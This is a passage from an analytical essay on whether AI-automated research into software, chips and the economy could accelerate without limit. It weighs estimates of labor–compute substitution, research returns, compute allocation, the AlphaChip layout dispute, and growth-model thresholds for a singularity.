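Another reply replaces compute in the equation with experiments, since researchers need compute only to run them. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many tests on such models. Software then increases both inputs. Doubling *L* and *E* together doubles *R* at any value of *σ*, so the condition for acceleration is again that *r* exceeds 1. Software may not improve both inputs at the same rate, and if *σ* is below 1 the slower-growing input will hold back the other, but a fixed number of chips would no longer stop the loop by itself.

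The skeptic can answer that small models are the wrong thing to test, because companies use better software to train more capable models and need to know what works for those. The useful experiments may therefore be close in size to the largest training runs. If such an experiment takes 1 percent of a company's chips for a month, the company can run at most 100 a month, no matter how efficient its algorithms become.

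Forethought doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments, since they may learn to extrapolate from smaller ones. It adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, that labor is useless without more frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate version, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the shortage. It also depends on the measured progress having come from better ideas, when part of it may have come from larger training runs.

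### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate *σ* for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. AI did little research for most of this period, so human staff could represent all research labor.

Their method relies on relative prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using a great deal more compute per employee. If they are poor substitutes, the ratio should have changed little. For a company that minimizes its costs, the production function implies:

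> ln(research compute / staff) = *σ* × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope of this line is *σ*. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies so that a company that always used more compute would not distort the result. They estimated a *σ* of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. On this estimate, labor can easily replace compute, and the need for compute to run experiments would not stop the software loop.

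The alternative model replaces raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu define this number as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Better algorithms do not change it, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion. When the size of training runs is added to the regression, the estimate of *σ* falls to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labor is worthless without extra frontier experiments.

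The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per employee. A twofold change in relative price has caused a sixfold change in the ratio of compute to employees, so *σ* is about 2.6. But suppose the company's training runs also became ten times as large. A frontier-scale experiment now costs five times as much as before, and the company runs only 40 percent fewer of them per employee, so *σ* is about 0.3. In both calculations, the company triples its spending on compute per employee, either because compute is cheaper or because it needs experiments that have become more expensive.

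Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. The raw-compute model rests on better data. However, adding the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of *σ*, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

They repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Variation | *σ*, raw compute | *σ*, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
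| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a different calculation of compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and so makes labor and compute complements. The consequences would be mild, since with equal weights the limit on research effort would be above 300, but the baseline finding of strong substitution evidently depends on how compute prices are calculated.

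The measure of research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for it came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They assumed this ratio for every company in every year. If the ratio is wrong but constant, the error only shifts the constant in the equation, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both estimates. This matters most for the model with frontier experiments, where the assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance.

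Training compute then appears on both sides of that regression, once as the control and once, divided by three, as research compute. The regression explains 98 percent of the variation, partly because of this overlap. The near-zero *σ* means that, among companies and years with similar training compute, staff numbers hardly varied with relative prices. That could happen because labor and experiments are complements, or because companies growing this fast do not adjust their hiring to the price of compute.

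Both authors later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call these findings inconclusive. The estimates show how much depends on the size of useful experiments, but they do not establish what that size is.

### How companies divide their compute

More recent figures cast doubt on the assumed ratio. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared companies' total R&D spending on compute with the cost of the final training runs of their released models. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the totals from documents the companies published when they listed their shares. They calculated the cost of the final runs from the size of each training run and assumptions about hardware prices and utilization.

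| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI therefore spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed a third as much. The two sources probably separate training from research differently. The other spending in the table includes experiments at various scales, data generation and models that the companies never released. The shares are also rough. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of spending overstates their share of actual computation.

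Companies evidently find experiments worth most of their research compute. This doesn't reveal *σ*, because they may spend heavily on experiments either because nothing can replace them or just because they are good value. But the figures do show that a company with a fixed supply of chips has limited room to relieve a shortage of experiments by reallocating chips. If OpenAI had given up its final training runs in 2024, it would have gained only about a tenth more compute for experiments.

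Serving customers also uses chips that could go to research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving its models. Moving all of the serving compute to research would have given Anthropic about two thirds more research compute, but it could do this only once, and it would have had no revenue from its models.

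AI researchers compete with experiments for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. As the share grows, each additional AI researcher increasingly takes compute from the experiments that the others need. If labor and experiments are complements, a company whose software keeps improving should eventually move chips back from its AI researchers to their experiments. In the running example, where AI researchers and experiments each have 100,000 chips, this could at most double the compute for experiments.

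### Gains that need larger training runs

Even with enough compute for experiments, a company may lack the training compute to benefit from what it finds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from the retraining experiments behind the lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates of software progress. A revised version reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, about half the figure Tadepalli used.

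Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. All other innovations in their reconstruction together contributed a factor of only 2.6. More than 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in efficiency therefore depended on large training runs.

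At small scale, algorithms may have improved much less over the same decade, only 20-fold for a run about a millionth the size of those in 2023. Chips improved more, since Moore's law implies about a 32-fold gain over ten years.

Growth in compute can therefore look like algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after a certain version of the transformer and had only trained larger copies of it every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over the LSTM would have grown by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an older transformer would have stayed at a factor of two. Someone who measured progress against the LSTM would report rapid algorithmic progress, all of which would stop when the training runs stopped growing.

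This affects estimates of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues use an *r* of 1, which assumes that efficiency triples every year. They also cite lower rates, based on work by Gundlach and colleagues, of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. These rates give an *r* of about 0.8 and 0.4, respectively. An *r* of 0.4 is too low for a company with a large but fixed stock of chips, because the company can still use algorithms that work best at its current scale. It loses only the gains that would have required larger runs.

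The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so small errors in the measured trend become large errors at the scale of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, and their reconstruction stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They may also have used poor settings for the LSTM, which would exaggerate the transformer's advantage. Their finding that this advantage grows with scale is more reliable than their estimate of the total.

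Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability *C* equals algorithmic quality *A* times training compute *T*, so better algorithms always help. They consider this instead:

> *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, has no effect because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If *T* then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. With *T* fixed, capability can never exceed *T*^2, no matter how many AI researchers work on the algorithms. But nobody would notice this limit as long as *A* and *T* grow together.

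Cunningham and colleagues note that if algorithms and compute were really so separate, researchers might by now have discovered algorithms for superintelligence that nobody had the compute to run. Their own reply is that perhaps researchers have found none because they had little reason to look for algorithms nobody could use, and no way to check that they worked. Researchers looked for ideas suited to large training runs because those runs were on the way. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they have, as university researchers with few chips already do.

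This reply is plausible, and if it is right, progress could be fast on fixed compute. However, the record of small training runs is not encouraging. Gundlach and colleagues combine their own results with other people's estimates for data and other improvements, and get a total gain of about 76-fold at very small scale between 2012 and 2023, or one doubling every 21 months. Many researchers had small budgets in those years. But the companies with the most money and staff were concentrating on large models, so the record does not show what millions of AI researchers could achieve if they all worked on small ones.

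Scale-dependent algorithms also make experiments harder to avoid. If a valuable idea looks mediocre in a small test, or even makes a small model worse, researchers who rely on small tests will discard it. Extrapolating from ever smaller experiments, as Forethought hopes researchers can do, is therefore least likely to work for the improvements that have mattered most.

### How to measure the limit

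An AI company could measure *σ* directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. The results would then not depend on assumptions about how companies respond to prices. Ho and Whitfill propose randomizing compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing both inputs.

A company might, for example, assign its teams to four groups: a normal one, one with twice the researchers, one with twice the experimental compute, and one with twice as much of both. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of *σ*, so if the last group made less than twice the normal group's progress, the shortfall would show how much work the researchers duplicate. The other two groups would then show how much increasing each input helps without more of the other.

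Doubling, however, is too small a change to be very informative. With equal weights and no duplicated work, twice the labor makes research 1.33 times as productive if *σ* is 0.5 and 1.41 times if it is 1. Few experiments could tell these apart. With 100 times the labor, the figures are 2 and 10. A company can give a randomly chosen team 100 times as many AI agents, but not 100 times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor because it is cheaper. It would also allow experiments with much larger increases in labor, closer to what full automation would bring, provided the agents can do the research. The cheapest alternative they mention is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, but this yields only opinions, and about changes too small to distinguish well between values of *σ*.

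In a related test by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than progress from spending on human labor. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and their budget covered both their own thinking and their experiments, so it is unclear whether they ran out of ideas or would have done better with a different split between the two.

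A convincing experiment would also have to last long enough for teams to adapt their methods to the new mix, since Forethought expects *σ* to rise as they adapt. It would then have to test the best ideas in large training runs, to learn whether gains from small experiments carry over and whether large experiments produce findings that small ones don't. As Ho and Whitfill point out, only organizations that can afford a frontier training run can run those tests.

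## Better chips without automated factories

If every chip did twice as much computing, the company in the running example could run two million AI researchers instead of one million, and together they could run twice as many experiments of the same size. Better chips therefore ease the shortage of experiments that may hold back software research on fixed hardware. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research behind these chips, while people and existing plants still make them. But chip research also needs experiments, and many of them take place in factories.

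### From a better design to more computing

Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Davidson and colleagues count the research and design work of all such companies as chip technology, and the loop closes only if AI can do all of that work.

Foundries and equipment makers mainly improve chips by fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. Designers can also get more useful computing from the transistors they have. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* lists designs that reduce the waiting. Some companies use different processors suited to different parts of the work, which increases useful computing without raising any processor's top speed. Others use faster memory, or build the structure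 of one AI model directly into the silicon. A chip built for one model's structure could be very efficient, but it may lose its value when researchers find a better structure.

If a new chip does twice the computing and costs the same to make and run, computation per dollar doubles. Better software can run on all of the company's 100,000 chips at once, but a better chip design helps only as factories deliver new chips.

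Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each run 10 AI researchers, for a total of 1 million. A new design runs 20 researchers per chip, and the company replaces a fifth of its chips each year. The total rises to 1.2 million researchers after one year and 1.4 million after two, and reaches 2 million only after five. A company that is also expanding gets the gain sooner, because new chips make up more of its stock, but it then depends on having more chips as well as better ones.

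Slow replacement delays progress without necessarily lowering its long-run rate. Suppose each year's design is twice as good as the last. Once the company owns five generations of chips, its average chip does 39 percent as much work as its newest. From then on, its total number of researchers doubles every year, as fast as the designs improve but about 16 months behind them. The old chips also matter less when the improvement is very large. If the new design were ten times as good, replacing the first fifth of the chips would already raise the total to 2.8 million researchers.

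### Why the return to chip research looks high

Most of the evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled 21 to 22 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so *r* is about 5. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues use this value for hardware, compared with about 1 for software and 0.32 for the whole economy.

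Moore's law is also the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than the 5.3 percent for the US economy. But chips improved by about 35 percent a year, so research productivity fell only a little with each doubling of the technology. The table compares the three values of *r*, assuming that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (*λ* = 1). The last column applies when AI does all the research and every doubling of the technology also doubles the number of AI researchers.

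| Technology | *r* | Research effort needed to keep up the pace after one doubling | Pace after one doubling in a closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | 1.15 times as much | 1.74 times as fast |
| Software | 1 | 2 times as much | unchanged |
| Whole economy | 0.32 | 8.7 times as much | 0.23 times as fast |

With an *r* of 5, a doubling of chip performance supplies far more researchers than the next doubling requires. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take 14 months and the third 8 months, and the equation would reach infinity in less than five years. This assumes that every new design immediately replaces every old chip.

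The value of 5 depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues used the spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. When they weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose only 8-fold, which implies an *r* of about 7. A broader definition gives a 26-fold increase and an *r* of 4.6. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold increase and an *r* of 2.6, but Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its research grew from almost nothing.

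All of these values are well above 1, unlike the estimates for software. But they measure transistor density, and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily do twice as much useful AI work.

### Whether design work alone earns this return

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. But companies spent some of that money on equipment, materials and test production. AI can replace the researchers without supplying any of these.

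In their 2025 research note, Davidson and colleagues assume that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers *r* from 5 to 3. They then double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained. They reduce this to about 4 because the easiest improvements will run out, and lower it a little further because many experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits. They conclude that *r* is still comfortably above 1. They put the chance that this loop alone would sustain acceleration at roughly 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for the software loop and 75 percent for the two together. These figures leave out delays people might cause, such as through regulation.

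The adjustments are rough guesses, and the doubling is especially uncertain. Without it, the same steps would give an *r* of about 2 before the last reduction. There is still a lot of room for error, because if labor and other inputs substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1, cognitive work needs to account for only a fifth of the inputs for *r* to reach 1.

The assumption about substitution matters more. Multiplying 5 by 60 percent is correct only if *σ* is 1. If *σ* is 0.5, even unlimited AI labor can raise research effort only 2.5-fold while equipment and test production, which have a weight of 40 percent, stay fixed. Progress would speed up once, then slow down. The high return would make the slowdown gradual, since chips could improve about 100-fold before progress fell back to its old pace. The burst would still be modest, because that improvement would take almost nine years,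 compared with 13 at the pace of Moore's law.

Another problem is that the spending data cover research but not the cost of new factories. Making denser chips has usually required new machines, many test runs, and a period in which engineers find out why some chips are faulty and correct the process. If this investment contributed to Moore's law, some of the apparent return to research was a return to building and running factories. Companies increased research spending and factory investment together, so their effects are hard to separate in the historical record. An AI system might work out a new manufacturing process in a day, but somebody would still have to build the machines and test whether they work.

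The return of 5 therefore applies least to the improvements that the chip-design loop could deliver most quickly, such as better layouts and less waiting for memory. These can use existing manufacturing processes, but Moore's law doesn't measure the return to finding them. Some also have a clear limit. For example, if a chip does useful work 40 percent of the time, eliminating all the waiting can raise its output at most 2.5-fold.

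Chip design and manufacturing may also be getting harder to separate. Arm's *Silicon Reimagined Report 2025* (2025) describes the two as increasingly entwined, after a long period in which designers and manufacturers worked largely separately. If good designs depend more and more on what happens in the factory, automating design alone would achieve less than it would have in the past.

### Physical limits and slow rounds

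According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, better chip technology could increase effective compute by about six orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits, compared with about 13 for software. Six orders of magnitude would take the company from one million AI researchers to one trillion on the same number of chips. At the pace of Moore's law, this would take about 40 years. Any such estimate is speculative because it includes technologies that nobody has built.

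The return to research should fall as chips approach the limit. Suppose it falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, as in Forethought's simulation of software progress. If *r* starts at 5, it stays above 1 until chips have improved about 60,000-fold, and if it starts at 3, until they have improved 10,000-fold. In the software example, where *r* started at 1.2, it stayed above 1 only until software had improved 46-fold. The chip-design loop has less room for improvement than software, but it could accelerate through much more of that room if the historical return carries over.

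Delays are a more immediate obstacle. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Google finished the designs of three generations of its AI chip, the TPU, and sent them for manufacture in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, 13 months apart. In November 2024, the October 2022 chip was still the latest TPU that Google had made public.

Companies can start designing one generation of chips before the previous one is in use, so new chips can arrive more often than these delays suggest. But the feedback from better chips to AI research takes longer, because AI researchers can't use a chip until a factory has made it and a data center has installed it. The AI systems designing the next generation may therefore run on chips from several generations earlier. If AI reduced design time from a year to a week, but manufacturing and testing still took a year, each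 round of feedback would take a little more than a year.

According to Ord's analysis in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can head toward infinity only if this generation time shrinks toward zero. That can't happen while people and existing plants make the chips. Progress could still accelerate for a while if the improvement factor grew with each generation. A large AI workforce might fit several generations' worth of ideas into one design, but without seeing how the intermediate designs performed. Ideas that require a new factory would take even longer.

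### What AI has done in chip design

The best-documented example is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the parts of a chip. A chip contains large blocks, such as memory arrays, and many smaller components, and their positions affect its speed, size and power consumption. AlphaChip places the large blocks on a grid one at a time. Conventional software then positions groups of smaller components, and the system receives a score based on wire length and crowding. AlphaChip learns from these scores by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In 2021, its developers claimed in *Nature* that in under six hours it could produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

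Google has used AlphaChip in real products. Goldie and colleagues, who developed the system, count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google also used 7 in Axion, a general-purpose data center processor. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip's advantage over human experts grew with each TPU generation. AI has helped design the chips that AI runs on, but we can't tell from the number of layouts how much more computing the chips do as a result.

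Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Goldie and colleagues objected to the group's original tests because the group had not let AlphaChip practice on other chips first, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, had stopped training early and had tested it on outdated manufacturing technologies. *Nature* investigated other complaints about the original AlphaChip paper and in 2024 published an addendum instead of a correction.

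Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's pretrained version, more computing power, longer training and designs for a more modern technology. In nine main comparisons, which covered three designs in three manufacturing technologies, the results were mixed but generally unfavorable to AlphaChip:

- Simulated annealing got a better overall score in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip did better on a measure of signal delays in six.
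- The commercial tool had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.
- Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases that involved larger designs.

AlphaChip also needed far more computing. For one large design, it used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial tool.

These tests answer most of the objections, but they don't show how AlphaChip performs on Google's own designs after practicing on earlier TPUs. As of November 2025, Google had not released all the code and data that outsiders would need to check this. Goldie and colleagues report a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with several ties. They also argue that Google would be unlikely to use inferior layouts in a multibillion-dollar project to promote a research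 paper. Google's TPU engineers were slow to trust AlphaChip, even after it was outperforming human experts on the usual measures.

Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, but weaker evidence that AI has made chips better than they would otherwise have been. If a conventional program could have found equally good layouts, AlphaChip contributes little to the loop, no matter how many TPUs use its layouts. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since Goldie and colleagues are defending their own system and Kahng was the senior author of an earlier layout program that Goldie's team claimed to have beaten.

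Evidence on newer systems is thinner. Cheng and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many other reinforcement-learning methods for chip layout since 2021, but have mostly tested them on old competition designs, without measuring the speed and power consumption of the fully wired chip. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek announced in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its language models, had simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to include in a future TPU. This goes beyond arranging parts that people have designed, but it improves only one circuit. To reproduce the return behind Moore's law, AI would have to develop new manufacturing processes and the machines that carry them out.

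## Paying for more compute when people still build the chips

In the economic loop, an AI company spends its earnings on more chips. Suppose the company in the running example sells enough of its AI's work to buy another 100,000 chips. Its two million AI researchers may then earn enough to buy 200,000 more, even if new ideas are hard to find. But people still have to make the chips and build the power plants that run them, so doubling the spending may not double the computing power added worldwide.

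### Several loops in one condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson and colleagues, combines the economic loop with the research loops. Its model has four sectors: production, software research, chip research and all other research. In each sector, AI does a share *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. Production covers everything the economy makes, including chips and electricity.

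To see where their condition comes from, we can follow a small increase in AI labor around the loops. AI labor depends on three things:

> AI labor = spending on chips × computing per dollar × work per unit of computing

Suppose AI labor rises by 1 percent. If AI does a share *f*_S of the tasks in software research, total software research effort rises by *f*_S percent. In the long run, software then improves by *f*_S × *r*_S percent, where *r*_S is the return to software research. Chips likewise improve by *f*_H × *r*_H percent, where *f*_H and *r*_H are the corresponding values for hardware research. Both improvements raise AI labor directly.

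The other two sectors raise AI labor by raising output, which pays for more chips. In production, 1 percent more AI labor raises the total supply of labor by *f*_Y percent. Output rises by less at first, because the stock of buildings and machines hasn't grown. But some of the new output goes into buildings and machines, and once these have caught up, output is *f*_Y percent higher.

Other research makes the whole economy more productive by *f*_A × *r*_A percent. Here too, higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again. The capital share, *α*, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Over all rounds, reinvestment multiplies the original gain by 1/(1−*α*), or about 1.7 if *α* is 0.4.

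Growth is hyperbolic if the four effects together return more than the original 1 percent:

> *f*_Y + *f*_S × *r*_S + *f*_H × *r*_H + *f*_A × *r*_A/(1−*α*) > 1

If the sum is below 1, growth slows unless the human population grows. With the returns from the previous section, the terms have these values when AI does all the tasks in a sector:

| Term | How it adds to AI labor | Value at full automation |
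|---|---|---|
| *f*_S × *r*_S | Better software | 1 |
| *f*_H × *r*_H | Better chips | 5 |
| *f*_Y | More output, which buys more chips | 1 |
| *f*_A × *r*_A/(1−*α*) | Higher productivity, which also buys more chips | about 0.5 |

Given these values, AI must do about 100 percent of the tasks to reach the threshold if it works only in software research, and 20 percent if it works only in chip research. The threshold is 17 percent if AI does the same share of both kinds of research, 50 percent for software research and production together, and 13 percent for all four sectors.

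The low thresholds all depend on the 5 for chip research, which makes up two thirds of the total, and they are hard to take literally. Chip companies have used software to arrange components for decades, and if that counts as automating some of the tasks, they may have passed 20 percent long ago without any explosion. One explanation is that extra computing doesn't always help much with an automated task. Once a program has found a good layout, running a thousand more copies will hardly improve the chip. But the condition multiplies the shares by the returns, so it counts every automated task as one where additional AI labor keeps helping.

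### Six years or sixteen

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in each of the other sectors, the equations reach infinity, which economists call a singularity, in about six years. If AI does 80 percent of software research, with the other sectors still at 5 percent, this takes about 16 years.

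The condition helps to explain this large difference. In the first case, software research contributes 1 and the other sectors together contribute 5 percent of 6.5, for a total of about 1.33. In the second case, the total is about 1.13. The excess over 1 is therefore about 2.6 times as large in the first case, and the singularity takes about 2.7 times as long to arrive in the second. In simple equations for hyperbolic growth, the time to infinity is likewise inversely proportional to the excess, for a given initial growth rate.

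The dates are therefore very sensitive to the return to software research. If *r*_S were 0.83, as in computer chess, rather than 1, the same proportionality implies that the singularity would come in about 13 years instead of six. If *r*_S were 1.26, one of the estimates for computer vision, it would come in between three and four years.

Several other assumptions affect the dates:

- The starting pace comes from years in which AI companies were quickly increasing their staff and their spending on chips.
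- The automation shares are inputs to the simulation. Six years is therefore not a forecast, since nobody knows when AI will do all software research.
- The returns to research do not fall as software and chips approach their limits.
- The tasks that people still do don't hold back the rest too much. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, but then AI's share of tasks has to keep rising.
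- Compute grows in proportion to output.

The last assumption matters most here because it determines in advance whether the economic loop can work while people build the chips.

### Who makes the additional chips

In standard growth models, people either consume output or invest it, and a dollar of investment becomes a dollar of capital. Davidson and colleagues treat compute in much the same way, without modeling chip plants as a separate sector with their own workers and machines. If AI takes over most office work and total output doubles, the economy in their model can therefore spend twice as much on chips and get twice as many, even if AI can't do anything useful in a chip factory.

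A simple illustration, which is not part of their model, shows what could change if the chip industry had a fixed human workforce. Suppose the industry's output depends on its plant, meaning buildings and machines, and on its workers:

> chips = plant^*κ* × workers^(1−*κ*)

Here *κ* is the capital share of the chip industry. With the same number of workers, 10 percent more machines and buildings would produce about 3.9 percent more chips if *κ* is 0.4, and 7.9 percent more if it is 0.8. The higher value may be more accurate for chip factories, which have very expensive machines and comparatively few workers. But people also have to build those machines and buildings, and if their number is also fixed, the chip industry can't get more of them simply by spending more.

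In the condition, the fixed workforce weakens the two terms that work by buying chips, but not the two that work by improving software and chips:

> *f*_S × *r*_S + *f*_H × *r*_H + *κ* × [*f*_Y + *f*_A × *r*_A/(1−*α*)] > 1

The table shows the effect on the thresholds. The first row uses the original assumption, and the last row assumes that extra spending produces no extra chips.

| Capital share of the chip industry | Chips from 10 times the plant | Threshold, software research and production | Threshold, all four sectors |
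|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chips proportional to spending) | 10 times as many | 50% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | 56% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times as many | 71% | 15% |
| 0 (no more chips) | the same number | 100% | 17% |

The threshold for all four sectors hardly changes. Davidson and colleagues' most striking result therefore depends heavily on the high return to chip research and little on buying more chips. If the return is that high, the loops could produce an explosion even if the number of chips never grew, as long as factories kept replacing old chips with better ones.

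The economic loop matters more if the return to chip research is lower. In their 2025 research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reduced that return from 5 to 3 to account for equipment and test production. In the simulation with 80 percent of software research automated, this lowers the total from 1.13 to about 1.03. With a fixed workforce in the chip industry, the total is about 1.01 if *κ* is 0.8 and 0.98 if *κ* is 0.4, so whether growth explodes depends on how chips are made.

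The date of the singularity can change a lot even if the condition for it still holds. If the return is the original 5 and 80 percent of software research is automated, removing the economic terms reduces the excess over 1 from 0.13 to 0.05. If the time to the singularity is inversely proportional to this excess, it comes after about 40 years instead of 16. This estimate is rough because slower growth in the number of chips would also lower the starting pace.

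Assuming a fixed workforce is too pessimistic for the first years. Chip companies and builders can hire people from other industries, and this should get easier if AI takes over many other jobs. If the workforce grew tenfold along with the factories and equipment, chip production could grow tenfold too. New workers need training, and some skills take years to learn. The economic loop would still not be closed, since it does not produce the workers it needs, but the chip industry employs a small enough part of the population that it could grow for a long time before running out of people.

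### Three channels

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loops differently. They distinguish three channels through which more capable AI leads to still more capable AI:

- In the core loop, AI finds better algorithms, and these make AI more capable.
- In the indirect economic loop, AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and more data. These make AI more capable even if the algorithms stay the same.
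- In the direct economic loop, the higher output pays for research compute, both for experiments and for AI researchers. They find better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable.

Acceleration sustains itself if the three channels together are strong enough. If we measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, we can write their condition as:

> *c* + *b* × (*t* + *d* + *e*) > 1

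The strength of the core loop is *c*. One more point of capability raises output by *b* percent. Capability rises by *t* points with 1 percent more training compute, by *d* points with 1 percent more data, and by *e* points with 1 percent more research compute, which leads to better algorithms. If AI has no effect on output, *b* is zero and only the core loop remains.

Cunningham and colleagues assume, as Davidson and colleagues do, that compute accumulates one for one with output, and they assume the same of data. Higher output therefore pays for as much additional compute and data as it can without a rise in the share of output spent on AI.

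Data could be an important part of paying for more compute. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, describes an economy that generates data as it grows and uses the data to automate more work. Additional data become less and less useful, but they do not wear out as machines do. In this model, accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, whereas accumulating both makes output infinite in finite time. Even a small effect of data on productivity can be enough. Suppose output is proportional to capital, but the data from 1 percent more output also raise productivity by 0.1 percent. Then 1 percent more capital raises output by about 1.11 percent, so a constant savings rate would make capital grow faster and faster.

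In this model, capital includes robots, data centers and computing power, and the economy can turn output into any of them. The model therefore doesn't show whether data would have the same effect if a limited number of people had to build the data centers.

### One company and the whole economy

Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can mean either a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop through one company's revenue is already running. As AI improves, the company earns more and can afford more chips, which it can buy without changing the market price much.

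Their calibration covers only the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. But their numbers allow a rough estimate of how strong those loops would have to be. The productivity gain is about 9 percent per point and 15 percent is needed, which puts *c* at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4.

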